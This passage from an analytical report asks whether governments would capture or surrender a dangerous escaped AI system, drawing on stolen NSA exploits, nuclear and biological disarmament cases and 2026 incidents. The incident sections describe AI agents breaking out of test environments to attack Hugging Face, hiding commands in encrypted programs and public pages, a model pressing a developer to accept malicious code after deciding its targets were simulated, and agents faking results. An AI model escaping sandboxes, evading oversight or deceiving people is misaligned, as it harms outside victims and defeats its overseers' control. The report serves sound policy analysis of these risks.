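Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticizes the NSA for seriously considering disclosure only when it could no longer keep the exploit from the public. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the process had worked, because the NSA told Microsoft and Microsoft released a patch. He thought the failure was that no senior official warned the world how urgent the patch was. But McNerney's defense covers only what the government did after the theft, and critics object mostly to what it did in the five years before. If the Shadow Brokers had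 published EternalBlue in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch ready, the damage could have been far worse.

Outsiders still cannot check most of the board's decisions. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (New America, 2017), published the day the charter came out, welcomed the release but called the process "highly secretive". The NSA's role as secretariat resembles that of the office that both recruited German scientists and managed their security files. The VEP is a better arrangement because several departments with no use for exploits have a vote. But much of what those departments know about a flaw's value must come from the agency that wants to use it.

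### American tools in Chinese hands

The NSA employee's fear that a target would notice a tool and use it themselves seems to have come true before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group called Buckeye had been using tools Symantec attributed to the Equation Group since at least 31 March 2016. Security researchers use the name Equation Group for hackers they believe to be part of the NSA. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* describes Buckeye as linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

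Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an attack that day on a target in Hong Kong, followed an hour later by one on an educational institution in Belgium. In both, the Buckeye group installed a version of DoublePulsar, a hidden program that lets attackers back into a computer. The Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar more than a year later. Unlike the leaked version, Buckeye's contained code for newer releases of Windows and an extra layer of disguise.

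This evidence makes it very likely that Buckeye got the program some other way. Symantec could not tell how, but its preferred explanation is that Buckeye recorded the network traffic during an American attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Symantec also considered a raid on a badly protected American server and a leak by an insider, but thought the technical evidence supported these less. Buckeye did not use the software that the Equation Group used to manage its tools, so it probably had only a few pieces of the collection.

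Symantec's press release presented a hypothesis from its analysis as a finding. According to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, the release announced the first case the company had seen of attackers "recovering otherwise unknown exploits and tools used against them".

Buckeye built a separate exploit to deliver DoublePulsar, relying partly on a Windows flaw that neither Microsoft nor the published American tools had revealed. It released a much better version of the exploit six months later. American prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017, but the tools were still in use in September 2018 and the exploit was still in development in March 2019. Either Buckeye survived or it had passed the tools on. A state that lets its hackers use a captured tool may lose track of it, as the original owner did.

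Itkin and Cohen found stronger evidence about a different Chinese-linked group, APT31. They were studying an exploit they named Jian, which gives an intruder full control of a Windows computer he has already entered. Jian collected a long list of details about the victim's version of Windows but used only three, which suggested that its makers had taken it from a larger toolkit. When they searched for other programs with the same distinctive table of settings, Itkin and Cohen found American tools from 2013 among the files the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

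They concluded that APT31 had held two versions of the actual American files and had cloned them in 2014. One sample contained an exploit compiled that October, more than two years before the leak. The exploit was in use from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017.

It is also uncertain how APT31 got the files. Check Point's *Jian* suggests that the group captured them during an American operation, either against a Chinese target or on a third party's network that China was also watching, or stole them from the Equation Group's own systems. Check Point also suspected that APT31 had used the clone against an American target, because the security team at the American weapons maker Lockheed Martin reported it to Microsoft. That suspicion is reasonable, but Lockheed Martin did not say where it had found the exploit.

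Buckeye was probably in much the same position as a state that can only record a remote AI agent's traffic, while APT31 was closer to a state that has the model weights.

### What Iran learned from attacks on itself

A state can also learn from an attack without copying any of its code. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) published an April 2013 NSA document that Snowden had leaked. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) describes it as a two-page briefing for Alexander before a planned meeting with Britain's equivalent agency.

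The document describes an attack on Iran's oil industry in April 2012. That August, according to the NSA, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers. The NSA called the two attacks similar and wrote that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others."

The Intercept took this to mean that Western attacks had helped Iran improve its own. It linked the document to Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel had reportedly used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, and which escaped onto the internet because of a programming error. But Engadget's *NSA leaks suggest Iran learned cyberwarfare from US attacks* (2015) points out that the document never mentions Stuxnet by name. In that passage, the NSA did not say who had attacked Iran's oil industry or that Iran had reused any of the attackers'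 code.

The document therefore shows what the NSA believed, and two similar attacks four months apart make the belief plausible but do not prove it, since Iran could have thought of destroying an enemy's data on its own. According to the same document, Iran began attacking American banks that August in retaliation for Western actions against its nuclear programme. Those attacks only flooded the banks' websites with traffic, a crude method that drew little from Stuxnet.

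### What AI has changed by 2026

When the NSA was using EternalBlue, finding a flaw like it took rare experts a long time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had reportedly found thousands of previously unknown flaws. A private company thus held the kind of secrets that an intelligence agency would once have spent years collecting. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

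Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises work by Google researchers, who found that the number of flaws made public rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. They saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. But when an AI agent found a serious flaw in a product for controlling computers remotely, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more joined within a week.

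AI affects a government's decision to keep a software flaw secret mainly by making others more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that rivals have a 5% chance each year of discovering a flaw. The chance that it is still secret after five years is about 77%. If AI raises the yearly chance of discovery to 40%, the chance that it stays secret that long falls to about 8%. This makes a kept flaw less valuable and more dangerous, and both are reasons to disclose it.

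Disclosure has become riskier too, because attackers can study an announcement or a patch and strike before most users have installed the fix. The Google researchers think AI may already be helping attackers do this. Patching is also slow. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) claimed in June that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. However, a security company with an interest in alarming its customers wrote the article.

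The American government has responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that resulted from President Trump's Executive Order 14409. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that companies can voluntarily send it the flaws their AI systems find, and that it checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes them to whoever can fix the software. An official at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that helps run it, said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He added that most flaws "can be safely ignored". The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

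Gold Eagle is meant to get flaws fixed. But the Department of War, the current name for the Defense Department, helps manage it, and some of the unpatched flaws Gold Eagle receives would be useful for attacking other countries. OpenAI's plan for the flaws its own models find gives outsiders less say, since the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

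The VEP was built for far fewer flaws than thousands a month. Its board of ten government bodies can debate a single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, but it can't do that for so many. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the coming increase in flaws requires the United States to change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations.

An AI that finds software flaws would also be much more valuable to a state than any single exploit. EternalBlue lost most of its value as people installed Microsoft's patch. A state that captured a model like Mythos could use it to look for another flaw after each patch.

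### Tools with no aims

EternalBlue had no aims of its own and did not adapt to the people who held it, so it worked the same way for the NSA as for the makers of WannaCry. Buckeye's exploit improved because programmers rewrote it. The NSA's engineers could fix EternalBlue's crashes without wondering whether it was deliberately underperforming.

WannaCry spread without anyone directing it, but it could not look for a new way into a patched computer, which a rogue AI system might be able to do.

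EternalBlue also got out only because somebody stole it. A captured AI system's files could be stolen too, but the running system might also escape by itself. In the made-up example from the start of the report, the state would accept a risk of up to about 9%. Suppose theft and escape are independent and each has a 6% chance. Each risk is below the limit, but the chance that at least one happens is about 11.6%. An agency that judged the risk from its experience with exploits would count only theft, and would keep the system.

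## States that gave up what they held

The drone in Iran, the anthrax at Sverdlovsk and the NSA's exploits are famous because states kept them. Such cases can show why states keep dangerous things, but not how often they do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 governments have something dangerous, and 20 keep it while 80 destroy it. Keeping it can lead to accidents, thefts and scandals, while destroying it rarely makes news, so historians might hear about half of the governments that kept it and a tenth of those that destroyed it. They would then know of ten that kept it and eight that destroyed it, and would wrongly conclude that most governments keep such things.

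The record may also undercount states that kept what they held, because a government that keeps something secretly and never loses it may leave no trace. Nobody has a full list of these decisions, so a few cases cannot show how often states give things up. But they do show what was different when states chose to do so. Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United States all gave things up between 1969 and 1995, although some CIA staff kept part of what their president had ordered destroyed.

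### Kazakhstan's uranium and warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,400 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Kazakhstan. The new country also had more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium, which contains a large share of the isotope used in bombs. The uranium was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. It was left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research group at George Washington University.

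American officials learned of the uranium in autumn 1993. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) says that much of it was suitable for weapons and that the plant was poorly protected. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* says there was enough for 25 Hiroshima-type bombs. That figure is probably too high. South Africa's bombs, which had a similar design, each used 50 to 60 kg, and at that rate the uranium would have made about ten.

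The uranium was worth much less to Kazakhstan than to a country with a weapons programme. The Soviet bomb designers had worked in Russia, and Kazakhstan would have had to build its own programme between two nuclear powers, Russia and China. It also had to guard the plant. Jeff Starr, a Pentagon official who worked on the removal, feared that a worker might steal some uranium to sell, or that terrorists or a hostile state might come for it. He also worried that if the American plan leaked, they would try to reach the uranium before the Americans did, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*.

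In December 1993 Kazakhstan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Having the uranium was now awkward as well as dangerous, and early in 1994 Kazakhstan asked the United States for help. President Nursultan Nazarbayev started the project with Russia's full knowledge, according to Kazakh accounts cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. *Operation Sapphire* (2020), from the American diplomatic history group ADST, describes Kazakhstan as eager to disarm and the United States as the obstacle.

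In November 1994 an American team flew 581 kg of uranium from Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan reportedly received about $25 million in cash and aid. The money must have helped, but it was a low price for enough uranium to make ten bombs, which suggests that Kazakhstan did not value keeping it highly.

The warheads were even less useful, because Russian officers guarded them and controlled the launch codes. Even so, in early 1992 Nazarbayev talked of keeping nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan for years. He agreed to give them up that May, about a week after signing a mutual defence treaty with Russia, and the last warhead left for Russia in April 1995. The United States, Britain and Russia also promised in December 1994 to respect Kazakhstan's borders. The uranium had left two weeks before that promise, so the promise is more relevant to the handover of the warheads.

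Kazakhstan has since used its reputation as a safe custodian. The IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel at the Ulba plant in 2017. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had complete control of its nuclear weapons, so its decision to give them up is harder to explain. It had spent $250 million on them since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each of the six bombs yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly the same as the Hiroshima bomb, and says a modified bomber could have delivered them. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* explains that the government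 wanted them to deter an attack and gain leverage over Western governments, whose help it would need in a crisis.

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989. On 26 February 1990 he ordered the destruction of the country's six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh. He did not tell Parliament about them until 24 March 1993. He explained that the danger had passed, since Cuban troops had agreed to leave Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending, and that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

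Some observers suspected that de Klerk also wanted to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC). He gave the order two weeks after releasing Mandela from prison, though the timing fits both explanations. If the observers were right, rival denial led to destruction here, whereas in Operation Paperclip it led to capture. Holding something keeps it from a rival only as long as the holder keeps custody, so a government that expects to lose power to that rival has to destroy it instead.

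South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and let inspectors in that November, but still did not mention its bombs. The inspectors found about 400 kg of weapon-grade uranium at the Pelindaba nuclear site and immediately suspected it had come from weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. By late 1992 the ANC was also pressing the government to disclose everything.

Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, give the IAEA's account of the inspections. The inspectors checked South Africa's declaration against old operating and accounting records and analysed the uranium. After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include the former weapons programme. Von Baeckmann and colleagues stress how much the work depended on South African cooperation, because the inspectors needed access to closed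 plants and historical records.

South Africa claimed to have destroyed every component of its nuclear weapons programme, including drawings and computer software, according to *South Africa* (2023). This made the bombs harder to rebuild, but it also removed evidence. South African History Online says the missing records complicated the accounting, and officials gave the inspectors thousands of pages of other documents to help fill the gaps. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that nobody verified the end of the country's chemical and biological programmes in the same way.

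The inspectors could check the nuclear claim long after the event because uranium cannot be copied, and whatever amount a plant produced has to be somewhere. There is no such check for model weights. A government that had deleted a captured AI system could show inspectors an empty disk, but it could not prove that no other copies existed.

South Africa also kept the uranium from its bombs, under IAEA inspection. The uranium was the hardest part to obtain. South Africa completed its first full-scale device in 1977 without a highly enriched uranium core because its enrichment plant had not yet made enough of the uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. South Africa therefore gave up the parts that were easiest to replace, although inspectors could notice if any uranium went missing.

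### Nixon ends the American germ weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but kept researching defences. It gave up a programme that had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology.

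Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics, which was an argument about H, the harm if something went wrong. But documents published by the National Security Archive show that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected criticism of the germ and chemical weapons programmes, so in April 1969 he recommended the policy review that led to Nixon's decision. Nixon's first announcement omitted toxins, and he added them after members of Congress commented on this.

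Historians have also suggested a strategic reason. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so germ weapons added little to its power. They could add a great deal to the power of a poorer country that could not afford nuclear weapons, so the United States would gain if everyone gave up germ weapons. This argument is persuasive and explains how Nixon could abandon weapons that worked. But the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, and it expanded its germ programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. One important difference is that Soviet leaders did not have to answer to a critical press or legislature.

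### Eleven grams of shellfish toxin

Nixon ordered the destruction of all toxin stocks except those needed for defensive research. The CIA had its own stock of germs and toxins at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory, including shellfish toxin, which attacks the nervous system and kills very quickly.

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of Senate hearings on the CIA's shellfish toxin, shows how little the agency had used it. Gary Powers, the pilot of a U-2 spy plane, carried some on his flight over the Soviet Union in 1960 so that he could kill himself if captured. The toxin was on a tiny drill bit hidden in a silver dollar, and he did not use it. The CIA also had a pistol that could silently fire poisoned darts, but there was no record of its use in an operation. By the late 1960s the project involved little more than storage.

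Nathan Gordon, a chemist who headed a small CIA branch, was in charge of the toxin. In February 1970 he drafted a memo that would have given the CIA's director, Richard Helms, the option of moving the stockpile to a private laboratory. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, he says that his superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to close the project instead of sending the memo. Gordon told Fort Detrick that the CIA was leaving and that the army could do what it liked with the stockpile.

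Some days later, according to Gordon, an army project officer called and offered to return the shellfish toxin before the army listed it for destruction. Gordon talked it over with two colleagues and accepted. They put it in a freezer in a vault in Washington and told no one above them. Gordon expected 5 grams but later learned he had received about 11. He deduced that the rest had belonged to the army. When a senator asked the new CIA director, William Colby, where the extra toxin had come from, Colby said the CIA did not know.

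Gordon's main defense was that he had considered the toxin a chemical, and so outside an order about biological weapons. This is hard to believe, because the memo he had dictated that February listed shellfish toxin in a plan for the CIA's "Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents". Edward Schantz, a former Defense Department scientist, told the Church Committee that there was "no question whatsoever" that Nixon's order covered the toxin.

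But the CIA's management made the mistake easier. Helms recalled giving an oral order to destroy the stock, and the senators could find no written one from the CIA. Gordon said no such order reached him. Helms had also testified that the official document was too secret to show lower-level staff, including the people who handled the poisons. By Colby's account, the former branch chief did remember his superior telling him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. He passed on the instruction, but left out the toxin because the CIA already had it.

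Cost is a more convincing explanation. Gordon's group knew the toxin had taken years of expensive research to develop, and he thought it might be useful for medical studies. Time reported that making one gram took about 100 pounds of shellfish. Schantz estimated that 11 grams was about a third of all the toxin anyone had ever produced. Colby told the hearing that the people who saved the toxin "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed".

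But nobody did any research with the toxin in the next five years. Gordon's group had valued it by what it cost to make, much as Edwin Hill had valued the Unit 731 data. The money already spent was a poor reason to keep the toxin, though replacing it would have been expensive too.

In 1975 Colby asked CIA staff to report any questionable past activities. One mentioned the work at Fort Detrick, and on 20 May a search of the vault found the toxin and a little cobra venom. A CIA official estimated that the toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed. Colby had still not destroyed it by the September hearing, because he needed it as evidence and academic researchers had asked him to save it. The researchers reasonably argued that it was very difficult to obtain, but this was also why Gordon's group had broken the rules.

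Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* quotes Helms calling the episode "an aberration". He may have been right, but it came to light only because Colby asked and someone answered, and Colby admitted he could not rule out that other officers had hidden something. An order to delete a captured AI system could fail the same way. Gordon's group needed an offer from the army, a secure vault and a freezer, but an engineer who thought it a waste to delete a remarkable model could hide a copy on a few disks in a drawer.

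### Which explanation fits

Five explanations for giving something up recur in these cases. The table lists Kazakhstan's uranium and warheads separately because Kazakhstan controlled only the uranium.

| Possible reason | Kazakhstan's uranium | Kazakhstan's warheads | South Africa's bombs | American germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low usable value | Yes, without bomb designers | Yes | Yes, once the threat faded | Yes, beside nuclear weapons |
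| No operational control | No | Yes | No | No |
| Security guarantees | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Payment | Yes | Some aid | No | No |
| Fear of an accident | Mainly fear of theft | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Yes, in Nixon's stated reasons |

Low usable value is the only explanation that fits all three countries. It would be circular if the only evidence of low value were that the states gave the weapons up, but each case has separate evidence. Kazakhstan had no bomb designers, the Cuban withdrawal from Angola reduced the threat to South Africa, and the United States had nuclear weapons and so had little need for germ weapons. Low value isn't enough by itself, since the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still kept its germ programme. In all three countries, keeping the weapons would also have caused political trouble at home or abroad, most of which the Soviet Union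 avoided by hiding its programme.

An escaped AI system would meet some of these conditions. Officials would have more reason to fear an accident than Nixon did, because the system would already have escaped its owners once. But none of these cases suggests that fear alone is enough to make a state give up something valuable. The state might also lack operational control if it had seized only the foreign end of a remote agent or if the weights were encrypted, as Kazakhstan lacked control of its warheads. With readable weights and enough computers, the state would have full control.

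Payment and security guarantees would be poor ways to get a state to give up a captured AI model. The United States could weigh the uranium it bought from Kazakhstan, and the Ulba plant no longer had that uranium once the aircraft left. A government that sold back a captured model could keep a copy. Guarantees also require each side to trust the other, and Russia has given states reason to doubt such promises. In 1994, when Ukraine was giving up its Soviet warheads, Russia gave it the same promise about borders that it gave Kazakhstan, then invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

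A model would also be cheaper to keep than uranium or germs. A government that holds those has to keep paying for guards or refrigeration, even if it never uses them. It could store a model's weights on a disconnected disk for almost nothing, and it could avoid the political consequences too, because no outsider would need to know it had them.

The remaining factor, usable value, would vary greatly between countries. A state with few computers would be much like Kazakhstan with its uranium, holding something that others could use better. A state whose own companies had equally good models would resemble the United States in 1969, which could give up biological weapons because it had something more powerful. A state with skilled engineers and large data centres, but no model of its own that was nearly as good, would be the most tempted to keep an escaped system.

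## What governments did when AI agents escaped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By early August, Anthropic had reported similar break-ins by its own agents, and a British government laboratory had admitted that agents it was testing had attacked strangers on the internet. These incidents are weak evidence of whether states would choose to capture a dangerous system, because the models seem to have stayed with the companies that made them. The legal steps governments took that summer over the most capable models are better evidence.

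### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out of their test environment on 8 July, guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

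Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's machines and ran small programs there, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the weights left OpenAI's hardware. A government that raided Hugging Face would have found a detailed record of the attack but no model to capture. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over five days, based on its own logs and on records from a machine the agents had used. The agents had encrypted many of their programs, and Hugging Face decoded most of those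 with the help of an AI model that anyone can download.

The agents also stored passwords and attack programs in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. If that company had been in a country hostile to the United States, that country's government could have copied them and learned how the attack worked without accessing the weights.

OpenAI stopped the agents itself. It began ending the test runs as soon as it had investigated an alert on 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using the experimental model's family and locked the weights. Six days later it found another version from that family and shut it down too. OpenAI had missed this version even though it was searching its own computers and had every reason to be thorough, so a foreign government trying to disable a system it had never seen before would probably do worse.

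OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It did not say that it had deleted the model. These steps count as disabling the model, but OpenAI can still run it later. In its account of the response, OpenAI mentions no government asking for the weights, the logs or a shutdown. By the time officials learned whose agents they were, OpenAI was already stopping them, so officials had little left to demand.

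Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a shared internal system. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents escaped again the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July alert did not realise how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI had built the barriers and trained the models itself, and a government holding a captured system would know much less about it.

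### Attacks during other tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three real organisations during security tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake left the test environment, which a private company called Irregular had provided, connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access.

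The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its targets as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal prototype, stopped on its own, although Anthropic thought it had already gone too far. OpenAI said that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment.

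The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science ministry, ran the next set of tests, giving agents a hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. It found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the exercise. It invented identities and pressed one developer, who refused, to accept malicious code. These agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, but they did more with it than AISI wanted.

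AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It ended the runs, quarantined the virtual machines and searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It also continued to study Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how researchers recreated the incident in simulations. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

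In AISI's tests, a government deliberately ran a model again after it had misbehaved, but it hadn't captured the model. AISI tested the models with their developers' safety filters off, which suggests that the companies cooperated, and it published the results. A state with a captured copy could also claim to be studying it, but no developer could cut off the state's access if the work went wrong.

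### What the silence is worth

None of these accounts describes a government seizing or sheltering an AI system. This is weak evidence that governments would not want to, because no foreign state is known to have had a rogue model's weights on its territory.

A state could have benefited from the agents without seizing anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed some stolen data and commands through public web pages. An intelligence service watching those pages could have copied both, probably without being detected. Similarly, the Buckeye hackers probably rebuilt American tools from recorded network traffic.

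Nearly everything the public knows about the incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and they can miss things. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, but it overlooked a batch from tests with internet access. It noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

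Outside investigators saw only part of the OpenAI case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. It also says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for a review of only the events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did with the model afterwards.

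METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models. Such investigations would make the public record more reliable, and they would also give developers another reason to keep a dangerous model, because investigators would need to run it.

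A company has to worry that its victims will go public first, as Hugging Face did. A government that had quietly copied a model would have no such victim to expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 5% chance that some state secretly held a rogue system, and a 10% chance that such a secret would have come out by now. Hearing nothing would lower the 5% only to about 4.5%.

### The order to keep two models from foreigners

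A month before the attack on Hugging Face, the American government restricted access to two models that had not escaped. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June.

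The government did not publish the order when issuing it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description, which said the order cited national security authorities.

The office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, later said that the department had "to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems" because they were so good at hacking (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The systems were shut down, but that was probably not the order's aim. As Anthropic described it, the order left Americans free to use both models, and a government that mainly feared losing control of them would have had to stop Americans too. The aim was probably to keep the models from foreigners, which is closer to denying them to a rival than to disabling them.

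As worded, the order covered foreigners from allied countries, including British officials, although Britain's AISI was testing Mythos 5 less than four weeks after the restrictions ended. An ally that needs another country's permission to study a dangerous model has some reason to want its own copy.

President Trump signed an executive order in June that lets the government assess the security risks of the most advanced models before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. A test of how well a model breaks into computers measures its value to an intelligence agency as well as its danger to the public. Assessing a model is still a sensible precaution, and it is not the same as using it as a weapon.

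### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI developers to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut a system down completely. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

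After a serious incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order a developer to act, but would have to consult the commerce secretary and the country's intelligence director. A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. It could go to court or ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The bill also requires a developer under an emergency order to "preserve the model weights and telemetry". Telemetry here means the records of what the system did. Investigators need both, and Lieu's office says the purpose is to learn from failures. But the preserved weights could also be used to restart the system after a shutdown. The developer keeps the weights, and the bill does not give the government a right to run them, though the secretary can demand documents and inspect the site to check that the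 company has obeyed.

A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, appears to go further. According to an unofficial summary on Congress Docket, it would require developers to give the government a system's code, training data and weights on request, as part of a testing programme. The government could then obtain a model without waiting for it to escape.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass it, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It defines a serious incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Lawyers for the government and OpenAI could dispute whether the test ended when the agents attacked an outsider. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain why the bill doesn't clearly cover the attack. The date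 also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He thinks such a law is very unlikely to let the government solve a cyber intrusion immediately. The events of July support him, because eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents, and the bill would then give a company 15 days to report an incident. He also warns that companies might do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

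The bill would work best against a remote agent, which its developer can cut off. If the weights reached another country, the American secretary could order the developer to switch off its own copies, but the foreign government would decide what happened to the escaped copy.

Between June and late July, the American government gained early access to the strongest models and tried to keep them from foreigners, while members of Congress sought the power to shut them down. The British government was testing one of the same models with its safety filters off. A government can consistently want both the capability and an off switch, and different officials wanted them for different reasons. But an off switch can make keeping a dangerous system more tempting. In the made-up example from the start of the report, the state would accept up to about a 9% risk of escape. If its officials put the risk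 at 12%, they disable the system. If they lower their estimate to 6% because they have a new off switch, they keep it, and the rest of the world faces a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

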